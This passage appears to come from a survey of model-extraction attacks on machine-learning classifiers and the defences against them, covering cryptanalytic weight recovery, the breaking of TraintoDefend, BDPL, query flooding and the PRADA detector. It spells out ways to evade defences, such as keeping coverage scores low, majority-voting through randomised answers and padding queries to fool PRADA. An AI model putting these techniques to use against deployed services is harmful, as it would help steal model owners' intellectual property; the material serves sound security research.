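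Ito, Miura and Todo (2025), in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?*, questioned whether the method is as fast as its inventors believed. The method can recover a neuron only if the attacker sees that neuron switch between on and off, and some neurons in trained networks are almost always on. Canales-Martínez and colleagues had found no such neurons in their trained networks. Ito and colleagues found that they become more of a problem with depth, and that the number of queries needed to see one switch grows exponentially. The attacker can ignore neurons that are always off, since they contribute nothing, but leaving out one that is almost always on causes errors in every later layer, which stop the attack.

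Ito and colleagues also proposed a way around the problem. A neuron that is always on acts as a linear function, so the attacker can recover its effect from the kinks of the next layer. The recovered network may not have exactly the victim's weights, but it gives the same answers unless one of those neurons switches off, which is extremely rare.

Signs were also hard to recover reliably. The 2025 method starts at a bend, follows the boundary in both directions and records which way leads sooner to a switch in a later layer. Each such comparison counts as a vote on the neuron's sign. In *Normal Alignment*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that on a CIFAR-10 network these votes were right only 52% to 57% of the time, barely better than chance. Their own method compares the two flat pieces of the boundary that meet at a bend. The neuron's weights influence the boundary only on the side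 where the neuron is on, so the piece on that side tends to line up with them more strongly. By combining this comparison with a system of equations, they recovered all 512 signs in a network with eight hidden layers. The older method, even when combined with equations in the same way, would have left the attacker with 2⁵² combinations to try. Like Canales-Martínez and colleagues, they assumed that the signatures were already known.

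Ito, Miura and Todo (2026), in *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*, used a similar comparison, which needs no extra queries because the attacker has already measured the bends. They then carried out the first complete attack on trained deep networks using only labels. The target networks classified digits or clothing and had four or six hidden layers of 16 neurons. The recovered networks agreed with them on over 98% of 100,000 inputs made of random numbers, but agreement on real pictures could differ.

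Networks that classify real images may be harder to copy. Biswas and colleagues recovered as many neurons as they could from two CIFAR-10 classifiers, using gradients, neuron states and weights read from inside the networks, and then trained the missing parts on the classifiers' labels. The copies agreed with the originals on only 56.40% and 58.29% of test inputs, so errors in the remaining weights can spoil the predictions even when many weights are known.

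### Convolutional networks

Most image classifiers use convolutional layers instead of connecting every neuron to every pixel. A convolutional layer slides a small grid of weights, called a kernel, across the image and applies the same weights at every position. It is a special case of a fully connected layer, and Canales-Martínez and colleagues expected their attack to work on convolutional networks without changes. Attacks designed for these networks appeared only in 2026.

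*Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (Chen, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on LeNet-5, a small digit classifier with two convolutional layers followed by fully connected ones. Because a convolutional layer applies the same kernel at every position, the attack can combine bends from different positions and doesn't need to find the same neuron twice. It recovered both convolutional layers from labels in 12.65 hours, using about 2.1 billion queries. An earlier attack that used numerical outputs took 42 hours but only 164 million queries.

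The label-only attack used about 800,000 queries for each of the 2,550 kernel weights in LeNet-5's two convolutional layers. Carlini and colleagues needed about 30 queries per weight for their digit classifier, which had a single hidden layer and returned numerical outputs.

Chen and colleagues also found a much faster way to tell which bends belong to the same neuron. For the first layer of a CIFAR-10 network with 3,072 inputs and 832 neurons, their method took 6.36 hours, whereas they estimate the 2025 method would take more than 800,000 hours, or over 90 years. Their method also recovered 238 of the 256 neurons in the second layer, but they found the bends by reading gradients inside the victim network.

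### The largest network recovered so far

The sizes in this literature are easy to misread, because many results cover only one step of the attack.

| Attack | Answers | Victim's hidden layers | What the attack recovered | Assumed or read from inside |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Carlini and colleagues | numbers | 1 layer of 128 neurons | all 100,480 weights and biases | nothing |
| Canales-Martínez and colleagues | numbers | 8 layers of 256 | 2,048 signs | signatures |
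| Liu and colleagues | numbers | 8 layers of 8 | almost all weights | nothing |
| Tang and colleagues | labels | 8 layers of 64 | 512 signs | signatures, boundary directions |
| Ito and colleagues | labels | 4 or 6 layers of 16 | all neurons except those off always or almost always | nothing |
| Chen and colleagues | labels | LeNet-5 | both convolutional layers | nothing |

The largest network that these attacks have recovered in full from answers alone is still the one from 2020, which has about 100,000 weights and biases. Attacks since then have advanced by recovering deeper networks and by working without numerical outputs. By comparison, the ResNet-18 that Raj and Varma copied has 11 million weights, and their largest vision transformer has 303 million.

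Size is only part of the gap. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026), a study of attacks that measure a chip's power consumption, notes that query-based attacks don't apply to its targets, which were larger convolutional networks that calculate with 16-bit numbers.

A 16-bit number holds only about three significant digits, too few to show the tiny output differences that the attacker uses to calculate slopes. Ordinary image files cause a similar problem at the input, because they store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and the attacker needs to change a pixel's value by a millionth. Vision transformers generally use smooth functions instead of ReLU, so they lack the sharp kinks that the attacker looks for.

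The number of queries also affects an attack's cost and duration. The 3 million queries of the 2020 attack would cost about $4,400 at Google's price of $1.50 per thousand, and the 2.1 billion for LeNet-5's convolutional layers would cost about $3.1 million. Sending those 2.1 billion queries one at a time would take more than six years at the tenth of a second per answer that Tramèr and colleagues measured at Amazon.

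### Queries that no customer would send

An attacker who calculates a network's weights picks random lines through the input space, where almost every point looks like static, and then sends clusters of nearly identical inputs around each kink, where the slope of the output changes. In-domain photographs are useful to an attacker who trains a copy, but not for this method. They are scattered far apart, and a single output for each doesn't reveal the slope there, let alone where it changes.

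This makes the exact attack easier to obstruct than in-domain copying. An owner can obscure differences in the ninth decimal place of the model's outputs without affecting any honest customer. However, *Output Rounding Is Not a Free Defense Against Cryptanalytic Neural Network Extraction* (Noman, Vukelic and Jasuja) shows that rounding the outputs does not fully prevent the attack.

### A defence built into training, and how it failed

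Owners could also try to train networks whose neurons are hard to tell apart. Kurian and Aysu (2025), in *Train to Defend*, proposed the first defence designed specifically against cryptanalytic extraction, known as TraintoDefend. It adds a penalty to the training objective:

loss = ordinary loss + λ · Σ ‖wᵢ − wⱼ‖²

The sum runs over pairs of neurons in the same layer, wᵢ and wⱼ are their incoming weights, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty pushes neurons towards similar weights so that, in theory, they switch together. If neurons with outgoing weights c₁ and c₂ switch at the same kink, the gradient changes by c₁w₁ + c₂w₂, and the attacker can't separate the two contributions. Protecting the first layer should be enough, because the attacker needs that layer to recover the others.

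The defence adds no computation when the network answers queries, and it changed the accuracy of the digit classifiers by less than one percentage point. An existing attack took between 14 minutes and 4 hours to succeed against unprotected networks, but had not succeeded against protected ones after 48 hours.

This reasoning is flawed, however. Kurian and Aysu illustrate it with two neurons that have identical weights w. The gradient then changes by (c₁ + c₂)w, which has the same ratios as w, so the attacker still gets the right signature and can replace the two neurons with one without changing the network's outputs. The mixture misleads the attacker only if the weights differ, and then the neurons mostly switch at slightly different points, which a small enough step can separate.

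Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction*, measured how often neurons in the protected networks switched together. They took between 116,254 and 301,632 small steps around the kinks of each of six networks. With steps of 10⁻⁴·⁵ or less, no two neurons switched at once. Even with steps of 10⁻³, this happened in at most 3.4% of cases.

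The attack had instead failed because its test for whether two kinks belonged to the same neuron was too loose. The test required only that enough of their weight ratios agree, and for a network with 784 inputs, ten were enough. Kinks from different neurons with similar weights easily passed by accident. In each of the four protected networks that Wu and colleagues examined for this error, the attack confused every first-layer neuron with others, but it made no such mistakes in unprotected networks of the same sizes.

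Wu and colleagues replaced the test with one that uses all the weights the two measurements have in common. If p and q are the two sets of measured weights, the attacker finds the multiple of q that comes closest to p,

λ* = (p·q) / ‖q‖²

and accepts the match only if the remaining difference, ‖p − λ*q‖ / ‖p‖, is small and the biases agree at the same scale. With this one change, the share of first-layer signatures that the attack recovered rose from 0% to 100% in all six networks, with a relative error of at most two parts in ten million.

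They didn't go on to recover whole networks, and the deeper layers remain as hard to recover as they are without the defence. But TraintoDefend depended on keeping the first layer secret. When NC State (2025) announced the defence, Aysu said that people trying to get around security measures eventually succeed, which in this case took about a year.

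## Defences built for tabular models and why they fail on images

The earliest defences against model extraction protected models that take a small number of named features. Their designers expected an attacker who makes up inputs and searches for the model's decision boundaries. An attacker can copy an image classifier with in-domain photographs without doing either. Images also have thousands of input values, and several of these defences rely on calculations that fail at that size.

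### Path-finding on a decision tree

A decision tree classifies an input by asking about one feature at a time. Each route through the questions ends at a leaf, which holds the prediction. Suppose a bank uses this tree to decide on loans:

- If the applicant's income is below $30,000, refuse (leaf 1).
- Otherwise, if the applicant is under 25, refuse (leaf 2).
- Otherwise, approve (leaf 3).

Services such as BigML return an identifier for the leaf along with the prediction, and the path-finding attack of Tramèr and colleagues uses it. The attacker starts with any applicant, say a 40-year-old who earns $50,000, and gets leaf 3. Lowering the income to zero gives leaf 1, so there must be an income threshold between the two. The attacker finds it by repeatedly halving the interval, querying incomes of $25,000, $37,500, $31,250, $28,125, $29,688 and $30,469. The last two land in different leaves,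 so the threshold lies between them. The same search on age finds the threshold at 25.

Each threshold leads to a new leaf. A 24-year-old who earns $50,000 lands in leaf 2, and a 40-year-old who earns $29,000 lands in leaf 1. The attacker maps the edges of those leaves in the same way and continues until there are no new leaves to explore. Leaves 1 and 2 both refuse the loan, so the attacker needs the identifiers to tell them apart.

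Path-finding can't copy a neural network image classifier, because a neural network has no leaves to map. But the designers of the defences against path-finding hoped to extend them to other models, including neural networks.

### The extraction monitor

*Model Extraction Warning in MLaaS Paradigm* (Kesarwani, Mukhoty and colleagues, 2017) proposed a monitor that a cloud provider runs alongside a customer's model. The monitor uses one of two methods to estimate how much of the model each user could have learned so far, and warns the owner when the estimate passes a threshold.

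One is an information-gain score. The monitor trains its own decision tree on a user's queries and the answers, as an attacker might, and tests the tree on a validation set S supplied by the owner. The entropy of S measures how mixed its classes are:

Entropy(S) = −Σᵢ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of S in class i. The user's tree T sorts the validation records into its leaves. If the tree has learned something useful, each leaf holds mostly one class, and the average entropy falls. The fall is the tree's information gain:

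gain(S, T) = Entropy(S) − Σₗ (|Sₗ| / |S|) · Entropy(Sₗ)

where Sₗ is the set of records that land in leaf l. The monitor divides this by the gain of the owner's tree and reports the result as a percentage.

Suppose the validation set has 50 approved and 50 refused applicants, so its entropy is 1 bit. The user's tree sorts them into one leaf with 45 approvals and 5 refusals, and another with 5 approvals and 45 refusals. Each leaf has an entropy of 0.47 bits, so the gain is 0.53 bits. If the owner's tree separates the classes perfectly, its gain is 1 bit, and the monitor reports that the user has extracted 53% of the model.

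The other estimate is a coverage score, which saves the monitor from storing every query and training trees. For each user and each leaf of the owner's tree, the monitor records the lowest and highest value of each feature that the user has sent. These ranges form a box with the volume

Vₗ = Πⱼ (maxₗⱼ − minₗⱼ)

where the product runs over all features j. The monitor adds up the boxes for each class, divides by the total volume that the owner's tree gives to that class, and averages over the classes, weighted by how common each one is in the training data.

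In the loan example, suppose ages run up to 100 and incomes to $100,000. Leaf 3 then spans 75 years of age and $70,000 of income. A user whose queries in that leaf range from ages 30 to 60 and incomes of $40,000 to $75,000 has covered 30/75 of the age range and 35/70 of the income range. Multiplying the two gives 20% of the leaf.

Both scores can also deal with attackers who spread their queries over several accounts. Checking every group of five among ten users would mean scoring 252 combinations, so the monitor builds the group one user at a time, each time adding the user who raises the score most. When Kesarwani and colleagues simulated ten users who each sent 1,000 path-finding queries, the coverage score was 28% for the highest-scoring user, 51% for three users together and 69% for five.

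On tables with 7 to 37 features, the coverage score followed the copy's fidelity more closely than the information-gain score did. The coverage score works only with numerical features, because a range of categories has no volume. Kesarwani and colleagues left neural networks to future work.

### Coverage with 3,072 input values

The coverage score multiplies one fraction per feature, so it depends heavily on how many features there are. If a user has explored the same share of every range, the score is that share raised to the power of the number of features:

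| Share of each range explored | Coverage with 10 features | Coverage with 3,072 features |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 99% | 0.90 | 0.00000000000004 |
| 99.9% | 0.99 | 0.05 |
| 99.99% | 0.999 | 0.74 |

A user who has seen 99% of the range of each of ten features has covered 90% of the space, which triggers the monitor's alarm. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so seeing 99% of every range covers only about 4 parts in 100 trillion of the space, too little to trigger the alarm.

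The score can also rise sharply. An all-black picture and an all-white one together span the full range of every pixel, so if both landed in the same leaf, two queries would bring its coverage to 100%. An attacker can easily avoid this by changing every pixel value of 0 to 1, which nobody would notice. Pixel values run from 0 to 255, so the ranges would then never exceed 254/255 of the full width, and coverage couldn't rise above 6 in a million, however many pictures the attacker sent.

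These failures can be derived from the formula alone. A more basic problem is that volume in pixel space is a poor measure of what an attacker has learned, because natural images fill almost none of that space. Some later defences measure coverage in a network's feature space instead.

### A decision tree as a gauge of a neural copy

The information-gain score avoids that problem because it doesn't multiply ranges. To use it on an image classifier, the monitor would train a decision tree on pixels and treat the tree's progress as a measure of the attacker's. But each split in the tree tests only one pixel. If a cat moves a few pixels to the left, nearly every pixel value changes, and the image may follow a completely different path through the tree. A convolutional network handles such shifts far better.

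The attacker may also start from a network pretrained on ImageNet. A tree trained on the same answers has no pretraining, so the monitor would probably greatly underestimate how good the copy is.

The gain could also be an overestimate. A tree trained on many images may have so many leaves that most validation images each land in a leaf of their own. A leaf with a single image has zero entropy, whatever the tree predicts there, so the gain would be close to its maximum even if the tree's predictions were poor.

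The monitor can lag behind an attack even on tabular data. In *Monitoring-based Differential Privacy Mechanism Against Query-Flooding Parameter Duplication Attack*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2020) ran it on a logistic regression that detects spam from 46 features. After about 800 queries, the copy agreed with the victim on 69.90% of test emails, but the monitor's reading was 29.47%. The reading passed a 60% alarm threshold only after about 1,700 queries, when agreement had already reached 89.94%.

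Yan and colleagues attribute the lag to information lost in turning the user's knowledge into a tree. The gap is also exaggerated because fidelity and information gain use different scales. On a two-class problem, a copy that guesses at random agrees with the victim about half the time, but its information gain is close to zero. Even so, an owner who set the threshold at 60%, believing it meant 60% fidelity, would get the warning far too late.

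### Counting queries near the boundary

Quiring, Arp and Rieck (2018) protected decision trees with an idea from digital watermarking. A watermark detector decides whether a picture carries a hidden mark, and an attacker trying to remove the mark can probe the detector with pictures that it only just accepts or rejects. The defence sets a margin around the model's decision boundaries and counts the queries that fall inside it (Zheng, Ye and colleagues, 2019, *BDPL*).

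This works well against path-finding. With a margin of $2,000 on either side of the bank's $30,000 threshold, four of the attacker's six halving queries fall inside the margin. If honest applicants' incomes were spread evenly from zero to $100,000, only 4% of their queries would.

Juuti and colleagues object that both this method and the extraction monitor need simple, linear class boundaries, whereas a deep network's boundaries are highly non-linear. They add that neither method's designers measured its false alarm rate, which might be high because an honest customer may explore much of the input space. Juuti and colleagues didn't test either method themselves, although Yan and colleagues later cited these objections as proof that such defences don't work and raise many false alarms.

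The objection about non-linear boundaries is probably weaker than it looks, because an owner can test whether a query is close to a boundary of any shape by altering the query slightly and running the model again. But even with perfect distance measurements, the method would miss an attacker who uses in-domain photographs, because these fall inside the margin about as often as a customer's do.

### The boundary differentially private layer

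Zheng and colleagues also argued that ordinary traffic will eventually set off a monitoring alarm, because any group of users might be working together and the owner therefore has to add up everyone's queries. They instead proposed the boundary differentially private layer (BDPL), which sits between the model and the user and randomly flips answers to queries near the decision boundary.

The idea comes from differential privacy, a way of adding random noise to published results so that they reveal little about any one person's data. BDPL hides on which side of the boundary a query falls. The owner chooses a distance Δ, and every query within Δ of the boundary lies in a sensitive zone. For a model with two classes, the layer keeps the true answer to a query in the zone with probability

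p = 1/2 + √(e^(2ε) − 1) / (2 + 2e^ε)

and flips it otherwise. The owner sets ε, and smaller values give more noise.

The formula comes from considering two queries in the zone that get the same answer. Their true answers match if the layer kept both or flipped both, and differ if it flipped only one. BDPL limits how strongly the attacker can favour the first possibility, by requiring that

(p² + (1 − p)²) / (2p(1 − p)) = e^ε

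Solving for p gives the formula above. At ε = 0.01, Zheng and colleagues' main setting, the ratio is 1.01, and the layer flips 46% of the answers in the zone. Outside the zone, users always get the true answer. The layer also stores its randomised answers, so a user who repeats a query exactly gets the same answer.

To decide whether a query is in the zone, the layer raises and lowers each feature in turn by Δ and runs the model on each altered version. If any version gets a different class, the query is sensitive. With d features, this takes up to 2d extra runs. The layer stops at the first change of class, so a query near the boundary may need only a few runs, but a query far from any boundary needs all 2d.

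Zheng and colleagues tested BDPL on a table of edible and poisonous mushrooms and on Adult, a table of census data on whether a person earns more than $50,000. With each category in its own column, the tables had 113 and 109 features, so a query needed at most 226 extra runs of the model. A CIFAR-10 image needs up to 6,144, and a 224 by 224 colour image up to 301,056.

In the tests on tabular data, Δ was 0.125, with every feature scaled from −1 to 1. The attacker used line search, which, like path-finding, looks for boundary points between two inputs with different answers. BDPL lowered the copy's fidelity on queries in the zone by up to 12 percentage points. Flipping answers at random everywhere, at a rate that did the same overall damage to the copy, was 5 to 7 points less effective in the zone. In three of the four combinations of table and model, more than 80% of the answers were still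 true after 20,000 queries.

### BDPL on images

The same team (Zheng, Ye and colleagues) later extended the layer to more than two classes and tried it on image classifiers in *Protecting Decision Boundary of Machine Learning Model With Differentially Private Perturbation*. When the new version flips an answer, it returns the class on the other side of the nearest boundary. To save time, it tests only a sample of the features to find that class.

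The victims were small convolutional networks, and the attacker sent them ImageNet photographs shrunk to their input size. The attacker chose photographs either at random or with ActiveThief's two-step strategy, which favours photographs near the copy's decision boundaries. The table shows how much the copy's fidelity fell. The tabular result covers only queries in the zone, while the image results cover all test images.

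| Victim's data | Input values | Attacker's queries | Fall in fidelity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mushrooms, Adult | 113, 109 | line search | up to 12 points |
| Handwritten digits | 784 | random photographs | 1.5 points |
| Handwritten digits | 784 | photographs near boundaries | 4 points |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | random photographs | 1.5 points |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | photographs near boundaries | 2.7 points |

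So an attacker who searches for boundaries loses a few points of fidelity, and one who sends random photographs loses hardly any. Of the defences of this kind discussed so far, only this one has published measurements on images, and its own designers made them. Zheng and colleagues attribute the small effect partly to the attacker's queries, few of which fall near a boundary. They also suspect that their test for nearness behaves unpredictably when each input has thousands of values.

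A calculation supports that suspicion. Suppose the boundary near an image is flat and all d input values affect the answer equally. If the image is at distance r from the boundary, a change to one value alone must be r√d to reach it. In 3,072 dimensions, an image at a distance of 0.125 would need a change of 6.9 in that one value, but values range from −1 to 1, so none can change by more than 2. BDPL tests a change of 0.125, so it classifies the image as far from the boundary.

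An attacker who alters all the values together needs to change each by only 0.125/√3,072, or 0.002, which is less than a third of one brightness level out of 255. Adversarial examples work in much the same way, by adding up thousands of tiny changes, although real boundaries aren't flat and pixels don't matter equally. BDPL's test checks only changes to single values, which are among the least likely to alter a network's answer.

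The share of honest images in the zone therefore depends on how the owner measures distance. If the distance is the largest change to any one value, 0.125 allows every value to change by 16 brightness levels. Researchers usually limit adversarial examples on CIFAR-10 to changes of 8 levels, which are enough to fool an ordinary classifier on nearly every image. Nearly all honest images would therefore be in the zone, and a classifier's accuracy would drop from 95% to little more than 50%.

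BDPL's own test puts far fewer images in the zone. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, with Δ raised slightly to 1/7, the layer changed fewer than 10% of the answers. Since it flips 46% of the answers in the zone, at most about a fifth of the queries can have been in the zone by that test. An owner could enlarge the zone, but honest customers would then get more wrong answers.

Zheng and colleagues suggest measuring distance inside the network, at a layer with fewer values, or using the network's gradients. With either change, the test would need less computation and probably be more accurate. But neither would do much against an attacker with in-domain photographs, who doesn't need to send queries near the boundary more often than customers do.

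### What honest users pay

Xian, Hong and Ding (2022), in *A Framework for Understanding Model Extraction Attack and Defense*, asked how much a defence like BDPL hurts the attacker for each wrong answer it gives to customers. In their model, the owner answers at random in some region and truthfully elsewhere. If that region contains 20% of all queries, customers get wrong answers to half of those queries, or 10% of all queries.

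An attacker who sees only coin flips in that region can't tell the victim from a model that gives the opposite answer throughout it. Choosing the victim's version leads to no errors, while choosing the opposite one leads to errors on 20% of queries. If the attacker picks one at random, the expected error is 10%, the same as the defence causes for the owner's customers.

The published BDPL results on tables are close to this. With 1,000 queries, about 90% of the answers were true and the copy's fidelity was about 62%. With 20,000 queries, both figures were closer to 80%.

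The calculation assumes that the attacker finds the alternative as plausible as the real model. That assumption fails for a logistic regression, whose boundary is flat. Reversing every answer in a zone around the boundary would create three boundaries instead of one, and no logistic regression could behave that way. An attacker who knows that the boundary is flat and that the zone extends equally far on both sides can also locate the boundary halfway between the zone's edges. In such cases the defence harms customers more than it hinders the attacker.

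### Query flooding

BDPL's formula limits only what an attacker can learn from two answers, although BDPL's designers state that an attacker can't locate the boundary within the zone, however many queries they send. The layer gives the true answer more often than the false one, so an attacker who can get fresh answers to the same query can take a majority vote. At ε = 0.01, about 540 answers are enough to identify the true class 95% of the time.

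Li, Li and colleagues (2020) turned this into an attack in *Mitigating Query-Flooding Parameter Duplication Attack on Regression Models with High-Dimensional Gaussian Mechanism*. For a model with n features, the attacker chooses n + 1 suitable queries, sends each one many times, averages the answers, and solves for the weights as in the original attack on logistic regression. Yan and colleagues refined the attack so that the attacker keeps doubling the number of repeats until the averages are precise enough.

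Averaging works best against noise added to numerical outputs. BDPL returns labels, so averaging repeated responses gives the attacker the true label instead of the probability that an equation-solving attack requires. The attacker would still have to train a copy on the corrected labels or search for the decision boundary.

Li and colleagues report that, against logistic regressions protected by BDPL, the copy's fidelity on the mushroom table rose from 61% after 1,000 queries to 88% after 20,000. On two other tables, it started at 62% and 67% and also reached 88%. But they note that an ordinary attack on BDPL gets close to 90% with enough queries, so these figures don't show how much the flooding helped.

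Yan and colleagues provide a better comparison, using four tables with up to 112 features. Their copies of protected models had over 80% fidelity, close to that of copies of unprotected models. However, they set ε to 1, where BDPL flips only 16% of the answers in the zone, compared with 46% at the setting its designers mainly used. With 16% flipped, a majority vote over five answers is right 97% of the time. The experiment therefore shows that flooding defeats a weak version of BDPL, but it is weaker evidence that flooding defeats BDPL at the original setting.

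The attack also needs a fresh answer each time it repeats a query. Oliynyk and colleagues write in their survey that query flooding broke BDPL, but *Recent Advances of Differential Privacy in Centralized Deep Learning* (2023) adds that this holds only if the layer doesn't store its answers. The original design stores them. An attacker could probably avoid the stored answers by changing the sixth decimal place in each repeat, which makes it a new query at almost the same point. The owner could respond by rounding inputs before checking for a stored answer.

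Flooding is poorly suited to images. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that the attack becomes resource-intensive against computer vision models because these models have so many input values. An attacker with in-domain photographs also has no reason to use flooding, since BDPL hardly affects the copy.

### More noise as the attack progresses

Yan and colleagues respond to query flooding with a layer that adds more noise as a user learns more. To estimate what the user has learned, they replaced the decision tree of Kesarwani and colleagues with a monitor that compares queries directly with the training data. It calculates the correlation between each new query, together with its answer, and the training records, then subtracts the overlap with earlier queries.

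The layer sets the privacy parameter for query i to

εᵢ = √(k · (L_max − Lᵢ))

where Lᵢ is the estimated leak so far, L_max is the most the owner will allow, and k is a constant that spreads a fixed total of ε over the whole range. With k = 0.1 and L_max = 10, ε starts at 1, falls to 0.5 when three-quarters of the allowance has gone, and reaches 0 at the limit. With BDPL as the underlying defence, the share of flipped answers in the zone rises from 16% to 25% and then to 50%, at which point the answers there reveal nothing.

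In the spam example, the copy's fidelity was 69.90%. The new monitor reported 60.74%, much closer than the tree's 29.47%. The full defence kept the accuracy of copies between 50% and 60% under heavy flooding. The victim's accuracy ranged from about 84% to 96%, depending on the settings.

A busy customer would use up the allowance too, and then get random answers near the boundary. Yan and colleagues largely leave colluding attackers to future work, and say that the defence slows extraction down without preventing it. They also concede that it performs worse on models with many inputs. They tested it only on tables, so how badly it would do on images has to be inferred. The correlation between two pictures mostly reflects where the light and dark areas are. A white cat on a dark sofa may correlate strongly with a white van on a dark road and hardly at all with a black cat on snow, although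 the attacker would learn more about cats from the black cat.

Li and colleagues' earlier defence adds noise to both the queries and the answers, and chooses the amounts separately for each group of n + 1 queries. They designed it only for linear and logistic regressions, and its noise calculation relies on the model being linear. Even if it worked on a network, it would have to hold a single CIFAR-10 photograph until 3,072 others arrived to fill the group, or generate that many random queries itself.

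### Why randomised answers only slow the attacker down

These defences were designed to stop attacks that use query synthesis, a form of active learning in which the learner makes up inputs instead of choosing them from a collection. This can save many queries. To locate a threshold on one feature to within a thousandth of its range, an attacker who sends random values needs on the order of 1,000 queries, while one who repeatedly halves the interval needs 10. For a flat boundary in d dimensions, the number of queries that good methods need is roughly proportional to d times the number of halvings.

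Chandrasekaran, Chaudhuri and colleagues developed the comparison with model extraction in *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction* (2020). They argue that an owner can't stop such an attacker by flipping answers at a fixed rate, because a useful service has to be right more often than it is wrong, and the attacker can then average out the noise. If the owner flips a share q of the answers, independently each time, the number of queries grows by a factor of roughly

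1 / (1 − 2q)²

With q = 16%, the attacker needs about twice as many queries. With q = 46%, close to the maximum of 50%, the attacker needs about 156 times as many. That might make an attack too expensive, but a model that gave flipped answers to 46% of all queries would be of little use to customers. BDPL can use such a high flip rate only because it doesn't apply it to most queries.

The theory applies to simple models, such as those with flat decision boundaries, and gives no comparable guarantee for deep networks. Query synthesis is also harder with images because most made-up inputs look like static. But an attacker who trains a copy on photographs gets much of the benefit of averaging repeated queries without repeating any. If the labels are flipped at random, the wrong labels on some cat photos follow no consistent pattern, and the correct labels on many similar photos outweigh them.

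## Detecting an attack from its queries

A model's owner can monitor queries and block any account that seems to be copying the model, instead of changing the model's answers. Detectors for deep networks compare an account's queries with one another or with the victim model's training images. Either comparison can expose an attacker who sends synthetic images or unrelated photographs, but an attacker with photographs from the model's domain sends much the same queries as a legitimate customer.

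### Distances between queries

Juuti and colleagues designed a detector called PRADA to catch attackers who make new queries by altering earlier ones. The distance between two random points in a box nearly follows a normal distribution, and they expected the distances between an honest customer's queries to follow a similar one. An attacker who makes each image from an earlier one controls these distances, so their distribution should look different.

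PRADA handles each client separately. When a query x arrives, it takes these steps:

1. The victim assigns x to a class c.
2. PRADA measures the distance from x to every stored query of class c, and records the smallest one, d. For images, this is the straight-line distance between the two lists of pixel values.
3. If d is above a cut-off for that class, PRADA stores x. The cut-off is the mean of the distances recorded for the stored queries, minus their standard deviation, and it never falls. This keeps near-duplicates from filling the memory.
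4. Once it has more than 100 distances, PRADA drops any that are more than three standard deviations from the mean, and tests whether the rest look normal.

The last step uses the Shapiro–Wilk test, which calculates

W = (Σᵢ aᵢ d₍ᵢ₎)² / Σᵢ (dᵢ − d̄)²

where d₍ᵢ₎ is the ith smallest distance, d̄ is the mean, and the constants aᵢ come from the values expected in a sorted sample from a normal distribution. W is close to 1 for normal data and lower for other data. PRADA raises an alarm when W falls below a threshold δ, which the owner sets.

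With only three distances, the constants are −0.707, 0 and 0.707. Distances of 4, 5 and 6 then give W = 1, while 5, 5 and 8 give W = 0.75, the lowest value possible for three numbers. Jacobian-based augmentation also repeats distances, but many more times. It moves every pixel by the same amount λ, so if no pixel reaches the end of its range, each altered 784-pixel digit is exactly √784 · λ = 28λ from its original.

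PRADA records only the distance from each query to the nearest earlier one. The geometry of the input space doesn't guarantee that these distances follow a normal distribution, so the evidence for the method comes from experiments.

### How quickly PRADA raised the alarm

Juuti and colleagues tested PRADA on a handwritten-digit classifier (MNIST) and a traffic-sign classifier (GTSRB). In three of the attacks, the attacker started with ten real images per class (100 digits or 430 signs) and altered them. The targeted version pushes each image towards a randomly chosen class. In the fourth attack, the attacker sent 5,000 images of random pixels and then searched for the decision boundaries between them. The table shows how many queries each attacker had sent when PRADA detected the attack.

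| Attack | Digits, δ = 0.96 | Signs, δ = 0.87 | Signs, δ = 0.94 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Jacobian-based augmentation | 120 | 430 | 430 |
| Targeted alterations | 130 | missed | 440 |
| Random colour changes | not tested | 550 | 440 |
| Random pixels, then boundary search | 5,560 | 5,020 | 5,020 |
| False alarm rate | 0% | 0% | 0.1% |

Most of the alarms came soon after the attacker switched from real images or noise to altered ones. The model answered every query sent before the switch. A well-trained copy already had a fidelity of about 83% using only the answers to 100 real digits, so blocking the account at query 120 or 130 would have been too late to prevent a fairly good copy. The corresponding fidelity for traffic signs was 32%.

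PRADA also lets random noise through. Juuti and colleagues counted as honest any client that sent only random pixels, and set the detection thresholds so that these clients weren't flagged. An attacker who sends only noise, as Truong and colleagues did when they copied a classifier of house numbers, would probably go undetected.

The missed attack used a large step, a quarter of the brightness range, and the distances between the altered signs happened to be spread much like those between real ones. Raising δ to 0.94 detected the attack but also caused many false alarms for customers who send bursts of similar pictures. A self-driving car, for example, might send 30 pictures of the same sign as it approaches. These pictures are close to one another and far from pictures of the next sign, so their distances don't look normal either. The 0.1% in the table excludes such customers, and Juuti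 and colleagues concede that PRADA may not be reliable in every setting.

Even a false-alarm rate of 0.1% is significant, because it applies to each group of queries a client sends. The researchers simulated honest clients who each sent 6,000 images, split each client's images into 120 groups of 50, and counted the groups in which PRADA raised an alarm. At 0.1% per group, up to one honest client in eight could trigger an alarm within 6,000 queries.

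An attacker who knows how PRADA works can add filler queries that make the distances look normal. Juuti and colleagues estimated that this takes 3 to 10 fillers for each useful query. Hiding 1,600 queries to the digit classifier took 14,274 fillers. These figures are lower bounds because they chose suitable distances without making images to match. When they tried to make such images, adding random noise produced a second peak in the distances. Testing candidates one at a time worked for about 50 images, after which each new one took thousands of attempts.

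Memory could become a problem with larger images. Storing the queries of one traffic-sign customer who sent 6,000 images took up to 30 megabytes. An image of 224 by 224 pixels has 49 times as many values, so storing the same customer's queries at that size would take about 1.5 gigabytes.

### Why real photographs get past PRADA

An attacker who sends unaltered photographs has no reason to control the distances between them. Atli and colleagues, several of whom helped design PRADA, say it doesn't apply to attacks such as Knockoff Nets.

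Yao, Li and colleagues (2023) later measured this in *FDINET* while testing their own detector. They ran PRADA on batches of 500 queries to four victim models. The attackers either altered a few seed images or sent real photographs with Knockoff Nets or ActiveThief. The table shows the share of batches that PRADA flagged.

| Victim | Altered seed images | Real photographs | Honest queries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
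| CIFAR-10 | 100% | 28–39% | 36% |
| Traffic signs | 97% | 0–1% | 9% |
| Faces | 100% | 1–3% | 6% |
| Skin cancer | 98% | 26–28% | 1% |

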